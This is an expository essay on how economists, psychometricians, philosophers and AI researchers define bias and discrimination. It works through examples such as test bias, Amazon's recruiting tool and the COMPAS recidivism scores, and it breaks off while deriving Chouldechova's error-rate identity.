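Economists usually speak of discrimination, meaning different treatment of otherwise identical people from different groups, and classify it by its source. In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker described in 1957, an employer dislikes dealing with a group and will give up some profit to avoid doing so. In statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps described in 1972, an employer cares only about productivity but can't observe it directly, so they supplement what they know about an applicant with the average for the applicant's group. Economists typically assume that the employer knows the true average. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (2019), Bohren, Haggag and colleagues drop this assumption and treat discrimination based on mistaken beliefs as a separate kind.

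Suppose an employer gives applicants a test that measures productivity with some noise. If the score and the group's average deserve equal weight, Bayes' rule puts an applicant's expected productivity halfway between them:

expected productivity = (group average + test score)/2

The employer hires applicants from group A if their expected productivity is at least 60. Group A averages 60, so its members need a score of 60. The table shows how four employers might treat group B.

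| Source of discrimination | True average of B | Average the employer assumes | Expected productivity required of B | Score B needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Taste | 60 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Accurate group average | 50 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Mistaken group average | 60 | 50 | 60 | 70 |

The last three employers all reject an applicant from B who scores 65, although they would hire one from A with the same score. The employer with a taste for discrimination correctly expects a productivity of 62.5 but requires 65. The employer who knows that B averages 50 correctly expects 57.5. The employer who wrongly believes that B averages 50 also expects 57.5, when the correct figure is 62.5. This employer underestimates members of B by 5 points on average, and is the only one of the four whose estimates for the group are biased in the statistical sense.

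Hiring decisions alone can't separate these explanations. Researchers who send employers identical résumés under different names can therefore show that employers discriminate, but not why. Measuring both groups' true productivity only partly solves the problem. If B really averages 60, accurate beliefs can't explain the higher bar, but either taste or a mistaken belief could.

Bohren and colleagues ran an experiment in which this ambiguity would have misled researchers. Participants acting as employers saw the profiles of 20 workers who had answered a series of questions, and named the highest wage they would pay each one. They offered less to Americans than to Indians, and less to women than to men. The Americans had done as well as the Indians. The women had done worse than the men, and the gap in performance was larger than the gap in wages. An economist who assumed that the employers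 had accurate beliefs about performance would have concluded that they disliked Americans and men.

The researchers then compared the employers' beliefs with the results. The employers had expected the Americans to do much worse than the Indians and the women to do only slightly worse than the men, and these mistakes explained much of the apparent dislike. After learning the true averages, the employers changed their offers in the direction that corrected their mistakes. People whose false beliefs came only from dislike of a group would probably not have done so. A small online-style task can't show how common such mistakes are among real employers, and economists have seldom tested for them. Of 105 papers on discrimination that Bohren and colleagues found in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018, 65 discussed whether it was taste-based or statistical, and only seven tested for inaccurate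 beliefs.

Better information about individuals can also separate taste from belief. If each employer in the example averaged nine equally reliable tests, the group average should get only a tenth of the weight. B's required score would fall to about 61 for both employers who assume that B averages 50, but only to about 66 for the one who dislikes B. The mistaken employer would underestimate B by 1 point instead of 5. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) shows in a more general model that this correction tends to raise the average pay of groups that employers had underrated and lower the average pay of groups they had overrated.

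Some economists call accurate statistical discrimination "efficient" because it makes the best use of limited information. But although the employer's estimates are accurate on average, the employer treats people with equal scores unequally. The applicant from B who scored 65 may object that someone from A with the same score would have got the job.

### When a test is biased

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 led researchers to look for ways to measure unfairness in the tests that colleges and employers used, as Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) recount in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, gave a definition that researchers still use. A test is biased for members of a group if it consistently overpredicts or underpredicts their performance on the outcome its designers want to predict. To check a college admissions test, researchers fit a regression line, the straight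 line that best predicts grades from scores for all students together. They then check whether the members of any group tend to get grades above or below the line.

Suppose the line for the SAT, a US admissions test, predicts a college grade average of score/400. A student who scores 1,200 should then average 3.0 on the usual four-point scale. The table shows average results at two imaginary colleges, each with equal numbers of students from groups A and B.

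| College and group | Test score | Predicted grade | Actual grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First college, A | 1,300 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| First college, B | 1,100 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Second college, A | 1,200 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Second college, B | 1,200 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

At the first college, B scores 200 points lower than A, but if the line also fits each group at every score, the test is unbiased by Cleary's criterion. At the second, both groups have the same average score, but the test underpredicts B's grades by 0.1, so it is biased against B. When people call a test biased, they often mean only that one group scores lower on average. That gap may exist because unjust differences in schooling left some students less prepared, in which case the test accurately measures an effect of that injustice.

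Cleary compared Black and white students at three colleges. At two she found no significant difference between the groups' regression lines. At the third, the test overpredicted Black students' grades, which made it slightly biased in their favor. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, made a similar comparison among students who entered several highly selective US colleges between 2017 and 2023. Students from less advantaged high schools got about the same or slightly lower first-year grades than others with equal scores, so the tests did not underpredict their performance. These data cover only students who enrolled, and those who got in with low scores probably had other strengths. The researchers argue that this would not distort the comparison if those strengths were related to scores in the same way in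 every group.

Researchers disagree about how much bias there is. Aguinis and Culpepper, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, analyzed college data on about 30,000 Black and 304,000 white students and found that the lines predicting grades from test scores can differ between groups in slope as well as in height. A test might then underpredict a group's grades at high scores and overpredict them at low ones. They also cite simulations in which the usual statistical procedure tended to miss differences in slope and to find overprediction where there was none. Other specialists argue that the bias is small and that tests mostly overpredict the performance of underrepresented groups.

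Cleary's criterion takes college grades as the true value, but the psychologist Robert Thorndike objected in the 1970s that the measure of later performance may itself be unreliable or biased. If professors at the second imaginary college unfairly marked group B down by 0.2, both groups would average 2.9 and the test would count as unbiased by Cleary's criterion.

The criterion can also conflict with the economists' definition of discrimination. In the hiring example where B really averages 50, a score of 65 predicts productivity of 57.5 for a member of B and 62.5 for a member of A. A single regression line would overpredict B's productivity on average, so the test would be biased in B's favor. Using a separate line for each group would remove the bias, but the employer would treat people with the same score differently, which is statistical discrimination.

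### Bias and disparity as causal effects

Traag and Waltman ask what it would mean if researchers found that women do better at poker than men and called this a gender bias. It could mean that the researchers misestimated how well men and women play, that the players departed from the best strategy, or that they treated one sex unfairly. A researcher would probably control for years of experience to find out whether gender has an effect of its own. Traag and Waltman infer that researchers usually understand bias causally, even when they don't say so.

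They define a bias as a direct causal effect that people consider unjustified, and a disparity as a direct or indirect causal effect that includes a bias. This definition of "disparity" is narrower than the usual one, which covers any difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause.

Suppose women win more at poker only because they have played for longer, so gender has no direct effect on winning. If they have played for longer because poker clubs unfairly turn men away, there is a gender bias in club admissions and a gender disparity in winnings. Someone who wanted to help the excluded men would have to change the clubs' admissions, since it is fair for experienced players to win more. If women have played for longer because they enjoy the game more, and nobody thinks this unjust, the difference in winnings is neither a bias nor a disparity.

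The hardest judgment this definition requires is an ethical one, because data cannot establish whether an effect is justified. The boundary between direct and indirect effects also depends on how finely researchers describe the causes. Suppose a hiring panel gives women lower marks, apparently because they are women, but closer study shows that the panel is reacting to their clothes. If gender affects the marks only through clothing, it has no direct effect, so the marks show no gender bias under this definition. There may still be a bias against certain clothes, and the women's marks are just as low. The disparity is the same however finely the causes are described, because it concerns the total effect of gender.

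### Bias without a prejudiced person

Duke Power, a US company, required a high-school diploma for jobs that did not need one. Black applicants were less likely to have a diploma, so the rule excluded a larger share of them. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that the company's business needs did not justify the requirement. A manager who disliked no group and held no false beliefs about any could have applied the rule equally to everyone and produced the same result.

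Institutional bias is the usual name for rules and practices that favor some groups over others in this way, whether or not anyone intends it. Traag and Waltman would say that Duke Power had a diploma bias but no racial bias, and that the diploma bias led to a racial disparity in hiring. They treat redlining, the refusal of services to people in certain areas, the same way. An insurer that turns down applicants by ZIP code in a segregated city will mostly turn down people of one race. If using ZIP codes is unjustified, the insurer has a location bias. If landlords or sellers kept people of that race out of other neighborhoods, there is also a racial bias in housing. Either bias is enough to create a racial disparity in insurance, even if the insurer never learns anyone's race.

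Unprejudiced people may also adapt to the prejudice of others. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, a 2022 review, discusses models of job markets in which workers can't switch employers freely. In these models, if some employers dislike a group, all employers can end up making different offers to equally productive people, probably because members of the disliked group have fewer alternatives and so will accept less.

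In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, Zajko (2020) distinguishes two meanings of bias in writing on AI, inaccuracy and a pattern that people find undesirable. An image search that returns mostly men for a mostly male occupation may be accurate, but some critics would still call it biased because it reproduces an inequality.

Social definitions of bias differ in what kind of error they require, if any. Cleary's criterion requires wrong predictions, prejudice requires an unfounded opinion, and discrimination from mistaken beliefs requires a false belief about a group. Traag and Waltman's definition requires a departure from a norm of fair treatment but not a factual mistake, as does institutional bias when the term is used as a criticism. In-group favoritism, taste-based discrimination, accurate statistical discrimination and De Houwer's implicit bias require no error, although a critic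 can still judge them by a norm of equal treatment.

### Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition for computer systems

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum applied the social sense of "bias" to software. They call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favor of others. They consider discrimination unfair if the system denies someone an opportunity or a good, or gives them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science places their work at the start of algorithmic bias research as an academic field, and describes how they divided the sources of bias into existing social practices, technical constraints and the context of use.

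Their main example is a program that advises a lender on whether to give people credit. If it turns down people who consistently fail to pay their bills, it discriminates systematically but is not biased, because lenders have good reason to avoid such customers. If it systematically gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames, it is biased, because surnames are irrelevant to whether someone deserves credit.

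Friedman and Nissenbaum then imagine that a random glitch alters the credit record of an applicant with an ethnic surname and lowers the applicant's rating. The result is unfair to this person, but the glitch is no more likely to affect someone with a similar surname next time than anyone else. They conclude that the system is prone to random error but not biased. It would be biased if the program garbled records whenever a surname contained an accented letter, since the errors would repeatedly harm the same groups.

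Friedman and Nissenbaum also give an example of a systematic error without unfairness. During the Gulf War of 1991, a software fault made the US Patriot missile system less accurate the longer it ran without a restart, and contributed to the deaths of 28 Americans. The fault was a statistical bias in the system's timing, but they don't count it as bias because it did not involve unfair discrimination.

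Their surname example is easy to judge because they assume that surnames are irrelevant to credit. Suppose instead that people with certain surnames did miss more payments, perhaps because they had lower incomes, and the program had learned this correctly from the lender's records. The program would then resemble the employer who knows the true average of group B. It would still be biased by Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition if a surname is an inappropriate ground for refusing credit, however well it predicts repayment. The lender might disagree, and more repayment records would not settle the matter.

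## Which properties the definitions share

By Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, a computer system is biased if it deviates from a norm of fairness, does so systematically, and tends to favor some people over others. Zhai and Krajcik claim that definitions of bias across the natural and social sciences share these three properties. If they are right, the same tests will work for a scale that reads heavy, a doctor who ignores base rates, and a program that marks down people with ethnic surnames. But their evidence is thin, and philosophers who have looked for a common core of bias have found different ones.

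### Four reference works

Zhai and Krajcik saw no consensus on what bias is, so they looked for common features in the definitions from four reference works: the Oxford English Dictionary, the *Dictionary of Cognitive Science*, *The Science Dictionary* and Wikipedia as of December 2021. They call these works authoritative but don't explain how they chose them. Each work lists more than one sense of the word, for nine in total. In the table, "implied" means that a property follows from a definition's wording but isn't stated. For instance, a definition that attributes a distortion to a method implies that the distortion will recur whenever someone uses that method.

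| Work and sense | Bias is | Deviation | Systematicity | Tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, general | A tendency to favor or dislike a person or thing | No | Implied | Yes |
| Oxford, statistics | A distortion of a result that arises from the method | Yes | Implied | No |
| Cognitive Science, judgment | A systematic tendency to consider irrelevant factors and ignore relevant ones | Implied | Yes | In part |
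| Cognitive Science, learning | Additional knowledge that an algorithm uses | No | No | No |
| Science Dictionary, common | A preference for or against an idea, thing or person | No | Implied | Yes |
| Science Dictionary, research | A systematic deviation of a study's results from the truth | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wikipedia, general | Disproportionate weight for or against an idea or thing | Implied | No | Yes |
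| Wikipedia, science and engineering | A systematic error | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wikipedia, statistics | The result of unfair sampling, or of estimates that are inaccurate on average | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the nine senses states all three properties. The *Dictionary of Cognitive Science* comes closest with its sense for judgment, which mentions a systematic tendency and assumes a standard of relevance. But that tendency is to attend to the wrong factors, and it need not favor any idea, person or thing. Most of the other senses are either everyday ones, which describe favoring or disliking something, or scientific ones, which describe results that are systematically off. Zhai and Krajcik's list combines the properties of both groups, so it includes more than the properties they share.

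If a procedure's average error is not zero, it must be positive or negative, so any bias in a single number has a direction even when the definition does not mention one. For example, a scale that reads a kilogram heavy leans towards high readings. But Zhai and Krajcik describe the third property as favoring some ideas or entities over others, and the scale does not favor anyone. The definitions share this property only if a lean towards high numbers counts as a tendency.

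One exception is enough to disprove a claim about all definitions, and the "additional knowledge" of learning algorithms is an exception to all three properties. The four works sampled here are only weak evidence that all definitions share a property. If only half of all reference works mentioned a property, four picked at random would all mention it one time in sixteen. These four were not picked at random, and none comes from economics, law or research on prejudice, where some definitions of bias and discrimination require no error.

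Zhai and Krajcik also add restrictions. They describe deviation as the distance between observations and ground truth, the recorded answers that testers treat as correct. This suits a diagnostic program but not Duke Power's diploma requirement, which was objectionable because it excluded people unfairly and had no recorded answers to be compared with. Elsewhere they call bias the extent to which results are "systematically and purposely distorted". None of the nine senses includes purpose, and requiring it would exclude most statistical biases, which are unintended, like the error of a scale that reads too heavy.

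### Kelly: departures from a norm

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson 2024) applies this definition to an imaginary applicant, Mary, who is rejected from a graduate program in mathematics. If the evaluators ignored her excellent grades, they broke the norm that people should believe what the evidence supports. If they refused to consider her because they don't respect women, they broke a moral norm. In both cases they did something wrong, so calling them biased is a criticism.

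Kelly's definition explains why accusations of bias so often meet with counter-accusations. Suppose one editor thinks that fair election coverage gives every party equal space, and another thinks it gives each party space in proportion to its votes. Each will find the other's newspaper biased, even if both are honest. The definition also offers an explanation of the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to think themselves less biased than others. When people examine their own conduct, they compare it with norms they already accept and mostly find that it fits.

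The definition includes deviation and systematicity but does not mention a tendency for or against anything. Johnson gives the counterexample of someone who always pronounces the name of the logician Gödel as "girdle". This person systematically departs from a standard of correctness, but most people would call this a mistake and not a bias. Kelly himself discusses a similar case, in which a person makes the same mistake every time in long division. These cases are also a problem for Zhai and Krajcik. The mispronunciation always leans towards one wrong answer, so on a loose reading of "tendency" it has all three of their properties.

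Kelly's answer draws on symmetry. He argues that in typical cases of bias, someone breaks a norm that requires treating like cases alike. A referee breaks such a norm by penalizing one team for a push but not the other team for the same push. The person who says "girdle" does not obviously treat one thing worse than a similar thing. If a newsreader pronounced French and German names correctly but always garbled Nigerian ones, listeners would have more reason to call it bias, although each mistake might be no worse than "girdle".

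Kelly calls this an explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a messy everyday concept with a clearer one that is more useful for theory. Unlike a strict definition, it does not have to cover every use of the word, so a few borderline cases may not fit. That is reasonable in philosophy, but it makes the account less helpful to someone judging an actual accusation, since people tend to argue about borderline cases.

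Kelly also accounts for biases that nobody would criticize, such as that of a coin that lands on one side more often than the other. He distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias", which implies that something has gone wrong, from a non-pejorative sense, in which a thing breaks some relevant symmetry, whether or not breaking it is wrong. He illustrates the limits of symmetry with Buridan's ass, a donkey standing midway between two identical bales of hay. The donkey would starve if it insisted on treating like cases alike, so it would be right to break the symmetry by always choosing the left-hand bale.

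Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense. Kelly relies on that sense to defend his definition against apparent counterexamples and to answer skeptics who say that nobody can know the external world is real. He concedes that we are biased, in this sense, against the skeptics' hypotheses but maintains that we can know those hypotheses to be false. Berker argues that the distinction between pejorative and non-pejorative senses fails at both tasks. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), rejects the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse.

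Statisticians and medical librarians routinely use "bias" without criticizing anyone, which supports Kelly on this point. But Berker's doubt raises the possibility that the neutral and critical uses are two different words with the same spelling, like the bank of a river and a bank that lends money. If so, it would be a mistake to look for properties they share.

### Johnson and Antony: filling gaps in the evidence

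Johnson and the philosopher Louise Antony defend a different account, which extends the idea of inductive bias from learning programs to people. The same evidence usually fits more than one conclusion, a problem called underdetermination. On their account, a bias is any assumption from outside the evidence that narrows down the possible conclusions.

Johnson's main example comes from vision. When two shaded circles are printed on a page, one lighter at the top and the other lighter at the bottom, most people see the first as a bump and the second as a dent. The light reaching the eye fits at least three arrangements: a bump and a dent, a dent and a bump, or two flat circles. The visual system picks the bump and the dent because it assumes that light comes from above, which would make a bump bright at the top and a dent bright at the bottom.

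The assumption leads to the wrong answer here because the page is flat, but it usually leads to the right one in daily life because the sun is overhead. Johnson suggests that if humans had evolved in a deep sea lit from below, they would probably assume the opposite and see the bump as a dent. On her account, the assumption is a bias whether or not it leads to an error, and people could not see depth in a shaded surface without some such assumption.

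This moves the bias from the output to the rule that produces it. Johnson imagines three evaluators who each reject Mary:

- Mr. T has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thinking.
- Ms. O believes in equality but finds, for reasons she can't explain, that Mary seems less suitable.
- MatGPT is a program that compares applicants with past students who had successful careers, most of whom were men.

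All three go from the information that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable, so Johnson says they have the same bias in different forms. The differences still matter for anyone who wants to remove the bias, because an argument might change Mr. T's mind but would have no effect on MatGPT.

A fourth evaluator, Dr. R, looks only at standardized test scores and avoids any information about gender. If women score lower because they have less access to test preparation, and this wider pattern explains why Dr. R's method excludes them, Johnson thinks there is a case for calling the method gender-biased. Traag and Waltman would probably disagree and describe a bias in access to preparation that leads to a gender disparity in admissions, much as they describe Duke Power's diploma rule.

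Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, takes "bias" to mean a bent or tendency, and a bad bias to be one that operates in the wrong context. A magician can bias a coin by bending it slightly, and the audience may enjoy the result. Using the coin becomes wrong when the magician bets with it against people who think it is fair. Antony argues that human biases are similar. Children learn the grammar of their language by about age four, from speech that fits many possible grammars, so they must bring some assumptions of their own. Babies survive because particular adults care more about them than about other babies.

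People can easily agree that partiality is sometimes right. A reviewer of Kelly's book in Public Discourse imagines a woman at a swimming pool who deliberates impartially although she has a special obligation to one child in danger. Most people would think her callous, but not a lifeguard with a duty to everyone in the pool. People disagree about whether to call justified partiality "bias". Holroyd (2014), responding to an earlier statement of Antony's view, objected that researchers on implicit bias want to pick out the associations that cause problems, and a neutral definition also includes helpful ones. Holroyd suggested reserving the word for associations that distort judgment, which makes deviation from a norm of rationality part of the definition again.

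Johnson's account also seems to miss some clear cases. Kelly replied to her that many typical biases are not best understood as involving underdetermination. A manager who knows that the candidate from another department is better, but hires a friend anyway, has all the evidence she needs. A scale that reads heavy because of a worn spring doesn't draw conclusions from evidence. Johnson could answer that her account is an explication too. She also thinks the two accounts converge, because the donkey's identical bales leave its choice underdetermined. Regularly choosing the left bale therefore both breaks a symmetry and settles an open question.

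### Any deviation, or only asymmetry?

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias more broadly than Kelly does, as any "deviation from a standard". The standard may be statistical, moral, legal or of another kind, and each gives its own kind of bias. They note that women made up 7.8% of US aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions are statistically biased relative to the whole population. Whether either is also morally biased depends on how jobs ought to be distributed and how the imbalance arose.

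This definition has the advantage of allowing the same system to be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh. The car may match Pittsburgh's driving habits perfectly and still be biased if its makers intend it for the whole United States. Designers may even have to choose between biases. If the present allocation of health care is unjust, they might train an algorithm that helps to allocate care on data that reflect a better allocation. The algorithm would then deviate from current statistics to meet a moral standard.

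But a definition this broad also covers much that nobody calls bias. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, point out that every crime would be a bias, because it deviates from the standard of lawful behavior. An athlete who fell short of a team's standard at tryouts would have given a biased performance, even if only 2% of those who tried out met it. Danks and London also don't require the deviation to be systematic, so a single random slip would count as bias under their definition.

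Waters and Honenberger prefer Kelly's idea of symmetry and define bias as violating a symmetry standard relevant in the context. They sort most AI biases into three kinds. An error bias is a mismatch between a system's picture of the world and the world. An inequality bias is a difference in how the system treats people or data from different groups. A process bias is a difference between how the system reasons and some ideal way of reasoning, such as Bayes' rule.

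One case can involve more than one kind of bias. Waters and Honenberger imagine a hotel concierge who notices that many guests have medical licenses. All practicing doctors have licenses, so he concludes that these guests are practicing doctors. Most of them are researchers attending a pharmaceutical conference. His reasoning is invalid, which is a process bias, and he ends up with a false picture of the guests, which is an error bias. In another of their cases, a food charity promises to rank applications by need but puts all applications from certain areas at the bottom. It both breaks its own procedure and treats people unequally.

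The three kinds are useful for sorting complaints about a system, because a program can have a lot of one kind and none of another. But defining bias as asymmetry may be nearly as broad as defining it as deviation. If a mismatch between a model and the world is a broken symmetry, a mismatch between a person's conduct and the law seems to be one too, which would again make every crime a bias. Waters and Honenberger can say that no symmetry standard is relevant to the criminal, but then the definition depends mostly on what counts as "relevant". The narrower definition, that bias treats like cases differently, excludes ordinary crimes more convincingly. A thief who robs whoever is nearest is not biased, but one who robs only immigrants may be.

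### How AI researchers use the word

Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, collected 6,520 articles on AI, published after 2000, that mention bias. They ran the abstracts through a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. The model produced 39 topics. They dropped 15 that changed from one run to the next and six that were incoherent or had little to do with bias, which left 18.

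They then worked out what "bias" meant in each topic. The table compares six of these meanings with the three criteria.

| Topic | What "bias" means | Criteria it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive modeling | Systematic errors in a model's predictions | Deviation, systematicity |
| Image segmentation | A smooth distortion that corrupts MRI scans | Deviation, systematicity |
| Fairness and discrimination | Discrimination by gender, race or ethnicity | Deviation, tendency |
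| Computer vision | People's habit of looking at the center of a scene, which designers copy to predict where they will look | Systematicity, tendency |
| Search algorithms | A deliberate preference for more promising solutions | Systematicity, tendency |
| Neural network parameters | An adjustable number in the network | None |

Jarrahi and colleagues group the 18 meanings under two broad conceptions. In the technical conception, bias is a persistent divergence from accuracy. In the sociotechnical one, it is a deviation from equality or fairness between social groups. In both, bias is a deviation from a standard. The table's last three meanings fit neither conception well, because researchers who use them treat bias as a tool for making a system work better.

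The survey shows that AI researchers use the word "bias" in very different ways, but it is weaker evidence of how common each meaning is. A topic model sorts abstracts by vocabulary, and researchers can mention a network's bias terms without taking any view of what bias is. The coders interpreted each topic by reading its 20 most typical articles, at most 360 of the 6,520 in total.

Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, read fewer papers more closely, reviewing 189 from ten years of leading conferences. All were about bias related to human identity, but 155 of them (82%) gave no working definition. Of those 155, 61 gave examples, such as a translation program that assumes a doctor is male. The other 94 treated bias purely as a score to calculate. Ghosh and Wilson do not count a formula as a definition. If formulas were counted, the share of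 papers with a definition could be as high as 68%.

They have good reason to be strict, because a formula can leave out what people care about. One paper they quote measures gender bias in image search as the normalized absolute difference between the numbers of images of each gender. If this means dividing the difference by the total, a search that returns 70 men and 30 women scores 0.4, the same as one that returns 30 men and 70 women, so the score can't show which gender the search favors. It also uses an equal split as the standard, with no reason given.

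A few papers did better. Guan and colleagues, whom Ghosh and Wilson quote, define AI bias as a tendency to favor one individual or group over others "in ways that deviate from accepted standards". This definition includes deviation and tendency, and arguably implies systematicity. Most of the literature treats bias as something bad that researchers should remove, and 32 of the papers say so outright. Ghosh and Wilson disagree. They note that the word came into English from the game of bowls, where it referred to the uneven weighting that makes a ball curve. They also imagine a program that favors people by age, offering flu shots to older adults first because they are at greater risk.

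### The criteria restated

Most of these accounts can accept the three criteria if the wording is loose enough, although none of the criteria satisfies everyone.

An output, or the pattern that many outputs form, deviates if it differs from a standard that the person alleging bias can name. The definition includes patterns because of cases like the biased coin, where no single toss that lands heads is wrong, but a fair coin would not give 70 heads in every 100 tosses. Danks and London can accept this wording because it leaves open whether the difference is bad. So can Kelly, who would add that criticism is appropriate only if the norm is genuine. Johnson and Antony would reject it because they consider the assumption that light comes from above a bias even when everything it leads people to see is correct. One could reply that the assumption deviates from what the evidence alone supports,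 but they deny that anyone could or should meet that standard. De Houwer would also reject the wording, since his definition of implicit bias requires an influence on behavior but no standard.

Systematicity is the most widely shared criterion. It means that the difference recurs under stated conditions and does not average out. Kelly, Johnson, and Friedman and Nissenbaum all include it in their definitions, and most of the scientific senses that Zhai and Krajcik collected include it too. Danks and London's definition does not require it, and neither does the medical librarians' "any deviation".

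Tendency needs the most rewording. The differences must favor one answer, thing or group over alternatives that the standard treats alike. For Mary, the alternatives are men with the same grades. For the coin they are heads and tails, and for the heavy scale they are readings that are too high or too low by the same amount. Johnson can easily accept this criterion, because biases, as she defines them, select one conclusion from several that fit the evidence equally well. The researchers who correct distorted MRI scans would see no need for it, since they call the distortion a bias without asking what it favors.

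The restated criterion does not fully settle the "girdle" case either. Kelly's followers can say that the speaker treats no name worse than others like it. Hägele and colleagues count a language model's steady preference for one wrong answer as bias, so they could reply that the speaker always mispronounces "Gödel" the same way, though there are many ways to mispronounce it.

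## First test: deviation from which standard?

Anyone who calls an output biased is comparing it with a standard, so the first step is to name the standard. Suppose a company wants to know whether a program that scores job applicants is biased. It could compare the scores with recorded outcomes, such as the ratings supervisors later gave the people it hired. It could compare them with a better measure of job performance, such as the amount of work each person completed. Or it could check whether the program treats groups equally, for instance by submitting the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's name.

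Recorded outcomes already exist, often in large numbers, and nobody collected them to support a claim about bias. But they are a poor standard if they partly reflect how people treated each group. For example, supervisors who dislike women may give them low ratings, and a program that predicts those ratings will look accurate. We can detect the mistake if men and women to whom the program gives the same score differ on an independent measure, such as completed work. That measure usually costs more to collect, and it may have the same flaw if supervisors give the easier projects to men.

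Equal treatment doesn't require a true value, so critics can use it when nobody knows who the best applicants were. But it can mean equal rates of selection, equal rates of error, or the same treatment for individuals who are alike in relevant ways, and a program often can't provide all three. A version probably doesn't suit the case if a plainly harmless procedure would fail it, or if satisfying it makes some people worse off without helping anyone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that programs often achieve fairness, as these measures define it, by making every group worse off.

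### Amazon's recruiting tool

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon's engineers began building it in 2014 and trained it on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realized that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral, and it disbanded the team by early 2017.

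Zhai and Krajcik use this case to illustrate pseudo AI bias, their term for bias wrongly attributed to AI. They argue that a higher percentage of men among the favored candidates doesn't prove bias unless we know how many men and women applied and how many decisions were wrong. Suppose a tool recommends 80 men and 20 women. If 800 men and 200 women applied, it recommended 10% of each group. If 500 of each applied, it recommended 16% of the men and 4% of the women. Even that difference might be justified if more of the men were qualified, much as insurers can justify charging teenage drivers more because teenagers have more accidents.

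This is a good argument against relying on percentages, but Dastin's report doesn't give a percentage of men recommended. Its main evidence is how the tool treated words on the résumés. According to people who knew the project, the tool penalized résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. It also favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

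The standard for judging this evidence is equal treatment of similar individuals. If two résumés differ only in that one lists a chess club and the other a women's chess club, the tool should rate them equally, regardless of how many women applied. This standard resembles counterfactual fairness, under which a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person's gender been different and all other relevant factors the same.

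Insurers have accident records to show that youth predicts accidents. Dastin describes no similar comparison between the tool's ratings and how well anyone did the job, so that account doesn't support a possible reply from Zhai and Krajcik that the word might still predict worse performance. The ACLU's *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* argues that a program looking for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. If the ground truth is a company's past choices, a tool could match it perfectly and still penalize women because the company had. There is also no sign that the penalty made Amazon's tool more accurate, since it often recommended unqualified people and its results were almost random.

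The evidence for unequal treatment is therefore fairly strong, although it comes from anonymous sources and the size of the penalty is unknown. The harm to applicants is less clear. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

### COMPAS: two ways to count the same errors

Courts in parts of the United States use a program called COMPAS to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. It scores each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The program became a standard example of AI bias after ProPublica, an investigative news organization, published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* in 2016. The reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. They treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction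 of rearrest.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, score 1–4 | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, score 5–10 | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, score 1–4 | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, score 5–10 | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate: share of all defendants with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share scoring 5–10 among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share scoring 1–4 among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
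| Positive predictive value: share with a new arrest among those scoring 5–10 | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the false positive and false negative rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a high score. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, and several outside researchers answered that the scores meant the same thing for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) calls a score calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend, regardless of group. COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race, and the table shows that its positive predictive values were also similar for the two groups. This defense relies on a standard similar to Cleary's criterion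 for college admissions tests.

Both sides had their figures right, and Chouldechova gives an identity that explains why:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The identity follows from counting. The program correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of the people who have a new arrest. For each correct flag, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying these two terms gives the number of wrong flags per person with a new arrest. There are p/(1 − p) people with a new arrest for each person without one. Multiplying by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags per person without a new arrest, which is the false positive rate.

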